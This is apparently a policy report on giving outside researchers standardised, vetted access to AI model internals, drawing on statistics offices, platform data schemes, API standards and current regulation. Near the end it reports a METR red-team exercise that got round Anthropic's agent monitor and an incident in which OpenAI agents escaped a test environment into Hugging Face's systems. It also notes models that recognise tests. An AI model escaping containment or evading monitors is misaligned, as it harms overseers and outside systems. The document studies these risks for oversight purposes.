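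In the strictest setting, the researcher works in a monitored room, at a terminal with no internet access and no way to copy files. Some universities have small rooms of this kind, called SafePods, and approved institutions can connect from their own offices. Several thousand people hold accreditation. The main complaint is delay, especially when a project combines data from several departments and each department has to approve the project.

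Staff check every result before it leaves. A common rule requires each table cell to describe at least ten people or firms, but this isn't always enough. Suppose one table gives the total sales of 12 firms as £60 million, and a later one gives the total for 11 of the same firms as £48 million. Both tables follow the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the twelfth firm sold £12 million. Staff therefore also have to consider what they have already released. A model host that returns only probe scores faces a similar problem, since enough scores from one activation reveal the whole vector.

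Ritchie and others also sort outputs by type. Regression coefficients, which summarise a relationship across thousands of records, are nearly always safe to release, so checkers can pass them quickly and spend their time on small tables.

### Why Social Science One disappointed

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data, the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily announced Social Science One, a partnership with Facebook. A commission of academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook held and give up the right to publish research using it. Other researchers would compete for access through peer review. Charitable foundations would pay, and Facebook would have no say over the findings.

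The academic side worked, and by April 2019 reviewers had chosen more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions. But Facebook hadn't produced the main dataset, and its lawyers worried that sharing it would break privacy law. The foundations threatened to withdraw that summer, and in December the academics in charge complained publicly about the delay.

Facebook released the data in February 2020. They covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly, with random noise added to the counts to hide any individual's behaviour. The noise distorted counts for small groups much more than counts for popular links. For example, noise that typically shifts a count by 10 would barely affect a count of 40,000 but could change a count of 40 by a quarter.

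In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data it gave researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Studies based on the data had to be checked or redone.

Social Science One gave academics control over who took part and what participants could publish, but Facebook decided what data to provide and when, and nobody could compel it to provide any. Privacy law may have been a real obstacle as well as a convenient excuse. Article 40 addresses this through its delegated act, under which a reasoned request places the platform under a legal obligation and so gives it a lawful basis for sharing personal data.

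The faulty dataset shows a particular risk of developer-run interfaces. Researchers could see the totals but not how Facebook had produced them, just as a user of a closed model can't see whether "layer 30" really is layer 30. Giglietto caught the error because he had a second source to compare the dataset with. For a model, the second source could be reference experiments that an independent tester runs on the host's machines.

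### What a model host could borrow

Accreditation is the easiest part to copy. The ONS accredits a researcher once and lets her propose many projects over five years. Under Article 40(4), a researcher has to qualify again for each project, and Bruns notes that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each platform. The researcher who wants to look for her cheating pattern in three developers' models would be much better off with a single accreditation that all three accept.

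Independent decisions about access are also worth copying. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that AI developers control who gets into their access programmes and can favour research that suits their priorities, and recommended a programme with an independent mediator. The record of Article 40 suggests that independence won't be enough if the deciding body has too few staff or sets the burden of proof too high. Outside evaluators may get a week to test a model before its release, so a wait of 80 working days would rule out such tests. The body could instead approve a research group and a range of experiments in advance, then let the group start as soon as a model is ready.

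Output checks carry over if the host sorts results by type, as statistics offices do. An illustrative scheme might be:

| Result | Check before release |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe over 400 snippets | Automatic |
| One average activation vector per layer | Automatic, up to a total limit |
| Activations for every token | Human review, or analysis on the host's machines only |
| Text from a model with its refusals removed | Review by a specialist in the subject |

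### Where the comparison breaks down

Analysing hospital records doesn't change them, but fine-tuning a model creates a new one that may be more dangerous than the original, and the researcher can start using it before anyone has looked at an output. None of the five safes covers this. Before allowing training, a host would have to ask what the changed model might be able to do, who could prompt it, and when it would be deleted.

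Releasing model outputs also risks a different kind of harm from releasing statistics. Checkers at the ONS look for facts about identifiable people or firms, so a minimum count of ten makes sense. No such threshold exists for model outputs, because a few lines of working attack code could do serious damage, while a terabyte of activations might be useless to anyone except a competitor. Checkers would need to know about cyberattacks or biology as well as statistics, and two of them couldn't read the thousands of replies that a single experiment can produce.

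Privacy is often less of an obstacle to research on models than to research on patients or platform users, because many experiments on internals use only prompts that the researcher wrote. Facebook cited privacy to justify delay, but a developer would find that hard to do for such experiments. Exceptions include models that have memorised personal details from their training data and tests on real people's records, such as NTIA's example of checking whether a system discriminates between loan applicants.

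OpenSAFELY's practice of publishing everything would also need to change. Open code lets other scientists check a medical study, and the patients' records don't change in response. But a developer that read an auditor's code could train its next model to pass the test. An access body could keep the code confidential until the auditors retire the test, then publish it.

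## How have other AI interfaces become standards?

Outside access to platform data and medical records mostly came from a law or a negotiated agreement, but software interfaces usually spread without either. One company releases a working interface, and others copy it because copying saves them work or brings them customers. An interface that becomes common this way is a de facto standard, and AI already has several.

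### OpenAI's chat format

OpenAI released its Chat Completions API in March 2023. A program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it, and receives the model's next message. ChatGPT had just made OpenAI famous, so many programmers wrote their tools for this format first. Modular, an AI infrastructure company, points out that rewriting those tools for a different format is tedious and error-prone. A rival that accepted OpenAI's format could therefore win customers without asking them to rewrite their tools.

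A developer can switch between providers that accept OpenAI's API format in a few minutes. TanStack, a maker of web-development tools, lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen, Together AI and Fireworks among the providers that a program can reach with a new web address, key and model name. According to the tidyverse documentation for the programming language R, the inference engine vLLM also accepts the format, as does Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Google added support for the format to Gemini on 8 November 2024.

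Google and Anthropic kept their own formats as well. LLM-Rosetta's *API Standards*, the guide to a tool that converts between formats, describes Chat Completions as the most widely adopted but still covers five formats. Anthropic offers a layer that accepts OpenAI-style requests for Claude, but it drops audio and prompt caching and moves every system message to the start of the conversation. It also silently ignores most unsupported fields.

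OpenAI alone controls the format that rivals copied, and that format no longer gives full access to OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that programs must use a newer format, the Responses API, to have GPT-6 Astra call tools.

### The Transformers library

Hugging Face started what became Transformers in November 2018, as a PyTorch version of Google's language model BERT. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) gives figures for its growth between two major versions:

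| | Version 4, November 2020 | Version 5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Installs per day | 20,000 | More than 3 million |
| Model architectures | 40 | More than 400 |
| Compatible sets of weights | About 1,000 | More than 750,000 |

Automated systems reinstall software constantly, so the first row overstates the number of users. The other two rows are better evidence that model developers treat the library as the normal way to publish a model.

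A company that releases an open-weight model wants it to work in every popular training program and inference engine, and each of these once needed its own version of the model's code. In 2025, Hugging Face set out to make one version enough. Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library* describes the aim as making Transformers "the pivot across frameworks", so that a model added to Transformers would also work in other programs. On 11 April, vLLM (2025) announced that its engine could run models directly from their Transformers code. *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend* (Mellor and Lysandre, 2026) reports that by July 2026, running models this way was at least as fast as using vLLM's own hand-written versions for many architectures.

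Outsiders contribute much of the code, but Hugging Face decides what goes into a release. This has already affected interpretability researchers. The change in version 4.54 silently broke their experiments but did no harm to people who only wanted text from a model.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data. Suppose ten assistants each need to reach 100 services, such as a calendar or a code repository. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a connector for each pair, or 1,000 in total. With MCP, they write one piece of software for each assistant and each service, or 110 in total.

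Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP*, a directory entry, names the payments company Block among the first partners and says the release included development kits and ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Programmers could therefore try MCP that day. As more assistants supported MCP, each new connector reached more users, which gave the makers of other services a reason to write one.

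A year later, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits and 10,000 active servers. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, so Anthropic's direct competitors had adopted its protocol.

Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP only at that point, donating it on 9 December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as founding contributors, and has since announced 97 new members. Neutral control came too late to explain MCP's adoption, though it may help MCP keep its users.

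### Open Responses and its missing rivals

In January 2026, OpenAI promoted a standard more deliberately by launching Open Responses, a public specification, derived from the Responses API, for sending requests to models from any provider. In a blog post titled *Open Responses*, the programmer Willison (2026) called it the standard he had most wanted for language models. The launch partners listed in heise online's *Open Responses* include Hugging Face, Nvidia, Ollama and the model gateway OpenRouter, but not Google or Anthropic.

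Both had reasons not to take part. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* notes that competitors would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach if its format became the standard. They also had little to gain, because OpenRouter could translate requests for them. Willison expected OpenRouter's support alone to make the format work with almost every existing model. He had hoped that OpenAI would base the standard on Chat Completions, which many products had already copied. Providers that had already implemented Chat Completions now had to implement a second format.

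The specification is less than a year old, so it may still spread. IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft proposal from March, already calls the underlying Responses API a de facto standard. That overstates its adoption, since two of the three leading developers use their own formats.

### How developers withdrew token probabilities

An API provider can copy a format without copying all its functions. Chat Completions can return the log-probability, or logprob, of each token in a reply and of the most likely alternatives. Logprobs reveal very little about the model, but researchers have found good uses for them.

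One is checking whether a provider has changed a model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in return. They collected two batches of replies at different times and computed:

S = average over tokens of |mean logprob in batch 1 − mean logprob in batch 2|

Logprobs vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so they then shuffled the replies between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely produced an S as large as the real one, the model or the system running it had probably changed. On five small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made with small LoRA adapters were harder to detect. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text.

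They also monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four they contacted, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. Without this monitoring, a researcher who had used one of those services would have had no warning that her results might no longer hold.

The method needs logprobs, and in 2025 only 164 of the 710 services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Closed developers have since cut back further. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tracked their availability by model, and the developers' own documentation covers some newer releases:

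| Developer | What it used to offer | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 alternatives per token on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | None on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; smaller GPT-6 models only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Up to 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro | None on Gemini 3 models; unclear for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI | Up to 8 | None from Grok 4.20 onwards |
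| DeepSeek | Up to 20 | Still offered in May 2026, perhaps not on every reasoning model |

Google's reversal was the most abrupt. On 16 July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced logprobs on the company's cloud platform and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". By late October, users in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* were complaining that the function had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 without an announcement. It later worked again on at least some of those models. Hsiao dates the withdrawal to Gemini 3.0 Pro, although users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe preview versions that returned logprobs at first and then suddenly returned an error. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and the reply on Google's forum was that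 the models were working as intended.

xAI's newer models don't even return an error. According to xAI's *Inference API*, they silently ignore the request.

The developers have given little explanation. Logprobs can reveal confidential details of a model, including the width of its residual stream, and they make distillation easier. The spread of reasoning models is probably a factor too. Such a model often reaches its answer in hidden reasoning before writing it out, so the probabilities of the final words are less informative.

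Paying customers may also miss logprobs less than researchers do. Many used them to measure a model's confidence when it graded other models' work. Hsiao found that asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 now works better on some measures for OpenAI's newer models. The prompt warned against overconfidence and made the model argue both sides. A stated score can't reveal a silent change of model the way logprobs can, but few customers test for this.

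Other controls are disappearing too. In July 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that two new Flash models would ignore users' sampling settings, which control how a model chooses each token. Bucknall and Trager's 2023 list of functions for a research API included both token scores and a choice of sampling algorithm. The leading developers' public products now offer researchers less access to these two functions than they did in 2023.

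### Which of these forces apply to internals?

Companies that copied OpenAI's chat format could expect new customers, while a developer that copied a rival's research interface could expect only a few researchers with small budgets. Hardly any business would choose Claude over GPT because it could read layer 30 of both models in the same way. Compatibility would also make it easier for others to publish comparisons that rank the developer last.

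Standardizing access to activations would also take more work than standardizing a chat format. A company can support another chat format by adding a translation layer in front of its existing service, but access to activations requires work inside the inference engine and an adapter for a private architecture.

Logprobs are a discouraging precedent because the developers withdrew them even though the model computes them anyway, they add little data to a reply, and paying customers wanted them. Activations have fewer paying users and reveal far more, since a residual-stream vector can contain 16,384 numbers, compared with 20 logprobs per token. But the developers withdrew logprobs from products that anyone could buy, and they might be more willing to keep a sensitive function on a service for vetted researchers.

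Inference engines for open-weight models, by contrast, still return logprobs, and vLLM can now also save the residual stream. That feature was developed to meet a commercial need for faster models, but researchers wanted it too. TransformerLens and nnterp both build on Transformers code, and vLLM can run the same code at full speed. A set of names and calls that worked with that code could cover hundreds of architectures without separate work by each model's developer. Training calls have already spread this way, through the services and open libraries that copied Tinker.

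Closed developers also need access to internals for their own purposes, such as Anthropic's production monitors and Goodfire's work at OpenAI. A company that does this has already done much of the engineering, but would still have to open the access to outsiders and match a common format. Its staff don't particularly need a rival's layer names, but new employees and contractors who learned on open tools might prefer to keep using them. It is less clear that other businesses will pay to debug the models they use. Goodfire deprecated its steering API, Ember, after little more than a year, without saying why.

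An internals standard is therefore most likely to take hold first among hosts of open-weight models. If closed developers later support parts of it, how they handle the unsupported parts will matter more than it does for chat. A chat user may notice an odd reply if a field is dropped, but if a host silently ignored a researcher's steering vector, she would see no change in the model's behaviour and could report that the pattern had no effect. A host should return an error for any call it can't carry out, and publish a list of the calls each model version supports. Google had no such list for its version of OpenAI's format when Jiri_Podivin asked for one in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

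## Who could set the standard?

An interface that spreads by copying settles only the calls. The services that copied Tinker all accept `forward_backward`, but each decides for itself who may use it and how long a trained model stays available. For the internals of frontier models, a standard would have to cover five things:

| Part | What it would fix | Nearest existing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Names and calls | What "the residual stream after layer 30" means, and what a host returns if it can't carry out a call | NNsight, nnterp, TransformerLens |
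| Access levels | Which calls each kind of researcher gets | AL1 to AL3, from Charnock and colleagues |
| Security rules | Download limits, logs, isolation of users' code | The SL5 standard, for the machines that hold the weights |
| Researcher vetting | Who qualifies, and whether one approval works at every host | Accreditation at statistics offices |
| Reporting | What a published result must record | None that the field has agreed on |

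Each part of the standard needs a different kind of knowledge. Programmers who maintain open tools are better qualified to settle technical details, such as exactly where in a layer to take a reading or how to number attention heads, while a government agency is better qualified to vet applicants for security risks. Access levels have the widest support in principle, since RUSI's taskforce has also called for tiers that companies would share.

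Seven kinds of body could plausibly do some of this work. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Mandate | Knowledge of internals | Independence | Speed | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US standards centre (CAISSI) | Testing and standards | Some | In doubt | Fast, if it has staff | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | Some, plus outside experts | From developers, yes | Months | Legal powers |
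| CEN-CENELEC and ISO | Formal standards | Little so far | Companies help write the texts | Years | Only where a law refers to the standard |
| Network of national institutes | Shared testing methods | Strong in the UK | Varies by government | Months | Voluntary access |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry cooperation | Very strong | None from developers | Fast, if members agree | Members' own consent |
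| AI Evaluator Forum | Conditions for outside evaluation | Strong | Good | Months | Members can refuse to take part |
| Open-source consortium | None | Very strong, on open models | Good | Weeks | None |

### The US standards centre

The American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has written technical standards for over a century.

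The centre has had early access to closed models. The accounting firm EY reports that on 5 May 2026 the centre announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release. According to Newsday (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in June allowing the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, though developers can decline.

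Outsiders can't tell how deep this access goes, because the government kept the framework for its reviews confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, asked the president in September to publish it. Government testers may only be sending prompts, or they may already be reading activations under terms that would make a good first draft of a standard.

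The bigger problem is the centre's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the centre's staff were told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. The centre has no permanent director. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

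Closer ties to the president may bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people told the Associated Press. It could use the money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and less than it would cost to keep six five-trillion-parameter models loaded at the rent assumed earlier. But a standard-setter has to publish drafts and answer objections in public, which is hard for an agency that no longer publishes its test results. Foreign researchers would also worry about a vetting scheme run from the White House, after the government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Claude models in June.

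Congress could make the centre's position more secure. A discussion draft from June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the centre and a subtitle on independent verification.

### The EU AI Office and the formal standards bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has no model to sell, and it can compel developers to cooperate. It can also move fairly quickly. The outside experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter took nine months, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might indicate what will be expected of frontier developers worldwide. So far, though, the AI Office has contributed only the Code's general wording on access,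 and someone else would have to define the interface's calls.

Formal standards bodies have the opposite strengths, because their procedures are open and their results last. CEN and CENELEC write European standards, and ISO writes international ones, with national delegations that include company staff. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so a standard on evaluator access could eventually replace part of the Code. But neither the European committee's work on AI nor ISO's best-known AI standard covers how to read a model's activations. The committee has worked mainly on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the ISO standard concerns how an organisation manages AI.

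Formal standards bodies are also slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If someone had proposed one for internals in early 2023, the committee would probably have started from TransformerLens, with its rewritten models and hook names. The standard would have come out in early 2026, just before TransformerLens stopped recommending that approach.

### National institutes, evaluators and the industry's own forum

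National AI security institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and have since tested some models jointly. They have the skills to check that a host's calls do what they should. The UK already publishes vLLM-Lens, one of the few tools for reading and steering very large models at speed, and Singapore's institute took part in Google's double-blind pilot. But the institutes lack leverage over developers. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute, like Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

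The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that test other people's models. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. One condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This rule is useful because it ties access to the question being studied. An evaluator testing whether a model can write attack code may need only a version without filters. An evaluator testing whether the model suspects it is being tested and hides this has a good argument for access to its activations.

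AEF-1 doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient or, as Charnock and colleagues point out, when each method of access is necessary. An appendix that matched common audit questions to the smallest calls needed to answer them would fix much of this. Evaluators are the natural people to write it, and they could decline to endorse evaluations that fell short, though this only works if the developer can't find a less demanding evaluator.

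The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members employ the people who know how the closed models are built, so any standard for those models will need their help. They also have the most to lose from comparisons, and could agree on calls too limited for researchers to find anything awkward. The members haven't announced a common interface to model internals. The forum may soon matter more, because Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House task force will now communicate with the companies through it.

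### A consortium around the existing tools

The maintainers of NNsight, nnterp, TransformerLens and vLLM have done far more than any official body to define the calls used to access model internals. Their code is the standard, and anyone can run it. Bau and his co-authors have already presented NDIF to the US government as an example.

A consortium of these groups could agree on a short specification within months. The consortium would need to resolve dull but important differences, such as whether the last of 36 layers is number 35 or 36. The specification would also need money for maintenance and a host organization that no single laboratory controls. The Linux Foundation became such a host for the Model Context Protocol, though only after the protocol was already widely used.

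Such a group couldn't make a closed developer do anything. Its specification could still become a formal standard later, because ISO and its partner body IEC have a route for adopting specifications that outside groups have already finished. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, took this route. An open-source community developed it under the Linux Foundation from 2010, and it became an international standard in 2021, after companies had used it for years.

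### What the EU requires

Developers now face pressure from two sources, the stronger of which is European. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). But developers that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to outside evaluation, a requirement that was kept despite earlier talk of removing it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

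Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A signatory is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, or that it couldn't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

Both exemptions matter for research on internals. Under the first, whether two models count as similarly safe depends partly on their benchmark scores, but models with the same scores can differ internally in the way an auditor is looking for. The second could become easier to claim if the Code required deeper access, because fewer evaluators know how to use activations than how to write prompts.

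The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, but it does set a general standard. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The rule is somewhat circular, because access that no developer gives isn't yet the state of the art, so no developer has to give it.

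The AI Act itself goes further than the Code, but for a different group, the Commission and the independent experts it appoints. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

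"Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover a research interface, and source code is arguably more sensitive than a few activations. So the Commission could probably require a developer to let Commission experts run probes on a particular model. It couldn't use Article 92 to open the same interface to university researchers for their own studies. By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced using the power to examine a model's internals.

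Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations. A technical specification would fit better in those rules than in the Act, since the Commission can change them without amending the Act. Even requiring developers to support a named, public set of calls "or an equivalent" would give them a reason to build one.

### The White House accord

The American pressure is political. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

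1. Internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

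The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table combines the accounts in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

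| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
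| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

These commitments remain voluntary, with no stated penalty for missing a date. They set a December deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. Faisal adds that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to cover.

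Published accounts of the accord and its deadlines don't mention an interface to internals or a particular depth of access for the auditor. The third layer covers whether a company's controls work, which an auditor could determine from logs, interviews and test reports without examining activations. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments, so it might benefit from stricter rules for assessors, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

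The accord could still lead to a standard. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and it allows for the possibility that lawmakers will later turn its measures into rules. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Anyone who wants access to internals on the American agenda could try to influence that report and the companies' January standards. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

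### A standard now, or after methods settle?

The main reason to act now is that six companies are about to hire auditors, and each will negotiate what its auditor can see. Those terms will be hard to change once the companies have built systems and written contracts around them. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to spare both sides some of this negotiation. Researchers could also lose access while they wait for a standard, as they did when one developer after another withdrew log-probabilities and there was no agreed minimum to hold them to.

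The case for waiting is that nobody knows which methods will last. Sparse autoencoders looked like the obvious basis for an interface in 2024, but have since done poorly in several comparisons with simpler tools. In AuditBench, the best tools didn't use internals. A formal standard written around today's popular methods could force developers to maintain calls that researchers no longer use. It could also limit access, because a company might offer one layer's activations, declare that it met the standard, and refuse every further request.

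The strength of this objection depends on what the standard specifies. Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are partly rivals, but all can work from the residual stream at a chosen layer, so the quantity researchers need has stayed the same as methods have changed. The way researchers send experiments has been much less stable. NNsight went from recorded graphs to compiled code and then to source code. A standard could therefore define what a reading or a steering edit means and leave the format of the request to each host for now.

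Some other parts of the standard don't depend on interpretability research. A host can give each model version a permanent identifier and return an error for calls it doesn't support, whether or not researchers keep using sparse autoencoders. It can also vet researchers, as statistics offices have done for decades. Waiting for interpretability methods to settle wouldn't improve any of these rules much, and evaluators and hosts could agree on them in 2027.

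Gradients, training and access to single attention heads are better left as optional extensions. They reveal more about a model, their names vary more between architectures, and the evidence that they improve audits comes mostly from small models.

The sensible order for the core calls is a short public specification from the tool maintainers, then trials on open and closed models, then a formal standard. A national institute could supply the tests, perhaps 20 reference experiments with known results on open models. Once the specification had passed those trials, the AI Office could refer to it in its evaluation rules and update the reference when a new version came out. At least one trial would need a closed frontier model whose developer wrote the adapter itself, because hosts of open models can't show whether the specification works when the architecture is secret.

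## Would developers adopt it?

A trial on a closed frontier model needs a developer willing to write the adapter. The access developers already give outsiders is better evidence of that willingness than their statements about openness.

### What outsiders get today

The table covers closed models unless it names an open one. "Unclear" means that the company's public statements don't settle the question.

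| Developer | Raw reasoning text | Token probabilities | Activations | Checkpoints | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transluce, for a handful of models | Anyone, but not on the best models | Goodfire, on site | Apollo and METR, selected ones | Existing customers, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Probably METR, through internal tools | Nobody | Unclear | Chosen evaluators, before release | Unclear |
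| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Nobody on Gemini 3; unclear on Gemini 4 Argon | Anyone, on open Gemma models | Unclear | Anyone, on open Gemma models |
| Meta | Unclear | Anyone, on open Llama models | Anyone, on open Llama models | Unclear | Anyone, on open Llama models |
| xAI | Unclear | Nobody from Grok 4.20 onwards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The public is getting less access than it used to, while a few chosen evaluators are getting more under private contracts. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said its assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it planned to launch. Several developers gave deeper access for the early 2026 risk report, but each decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

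Evaluators have argued that testing a nearly finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitors and procedures, and a capable model may recognise a test. Access to activations would help mainly with the problem of models recognising tests, while the other two require evaluators to see how the company works.

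### From short visits to embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and Charnock also led the work on AL1 to AL3.

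In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

The second assessment followed a break-in in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Staff from METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but stayed for six. They couldn't query the model involved, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

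In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

The AI Evaluator Forum answered with an open letter on 18 September, which the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed along with dozens of others. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), its conditions were:

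- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company

Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This request is compatible with freedom to publish if the delay has a fixed limit.

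### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. It is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

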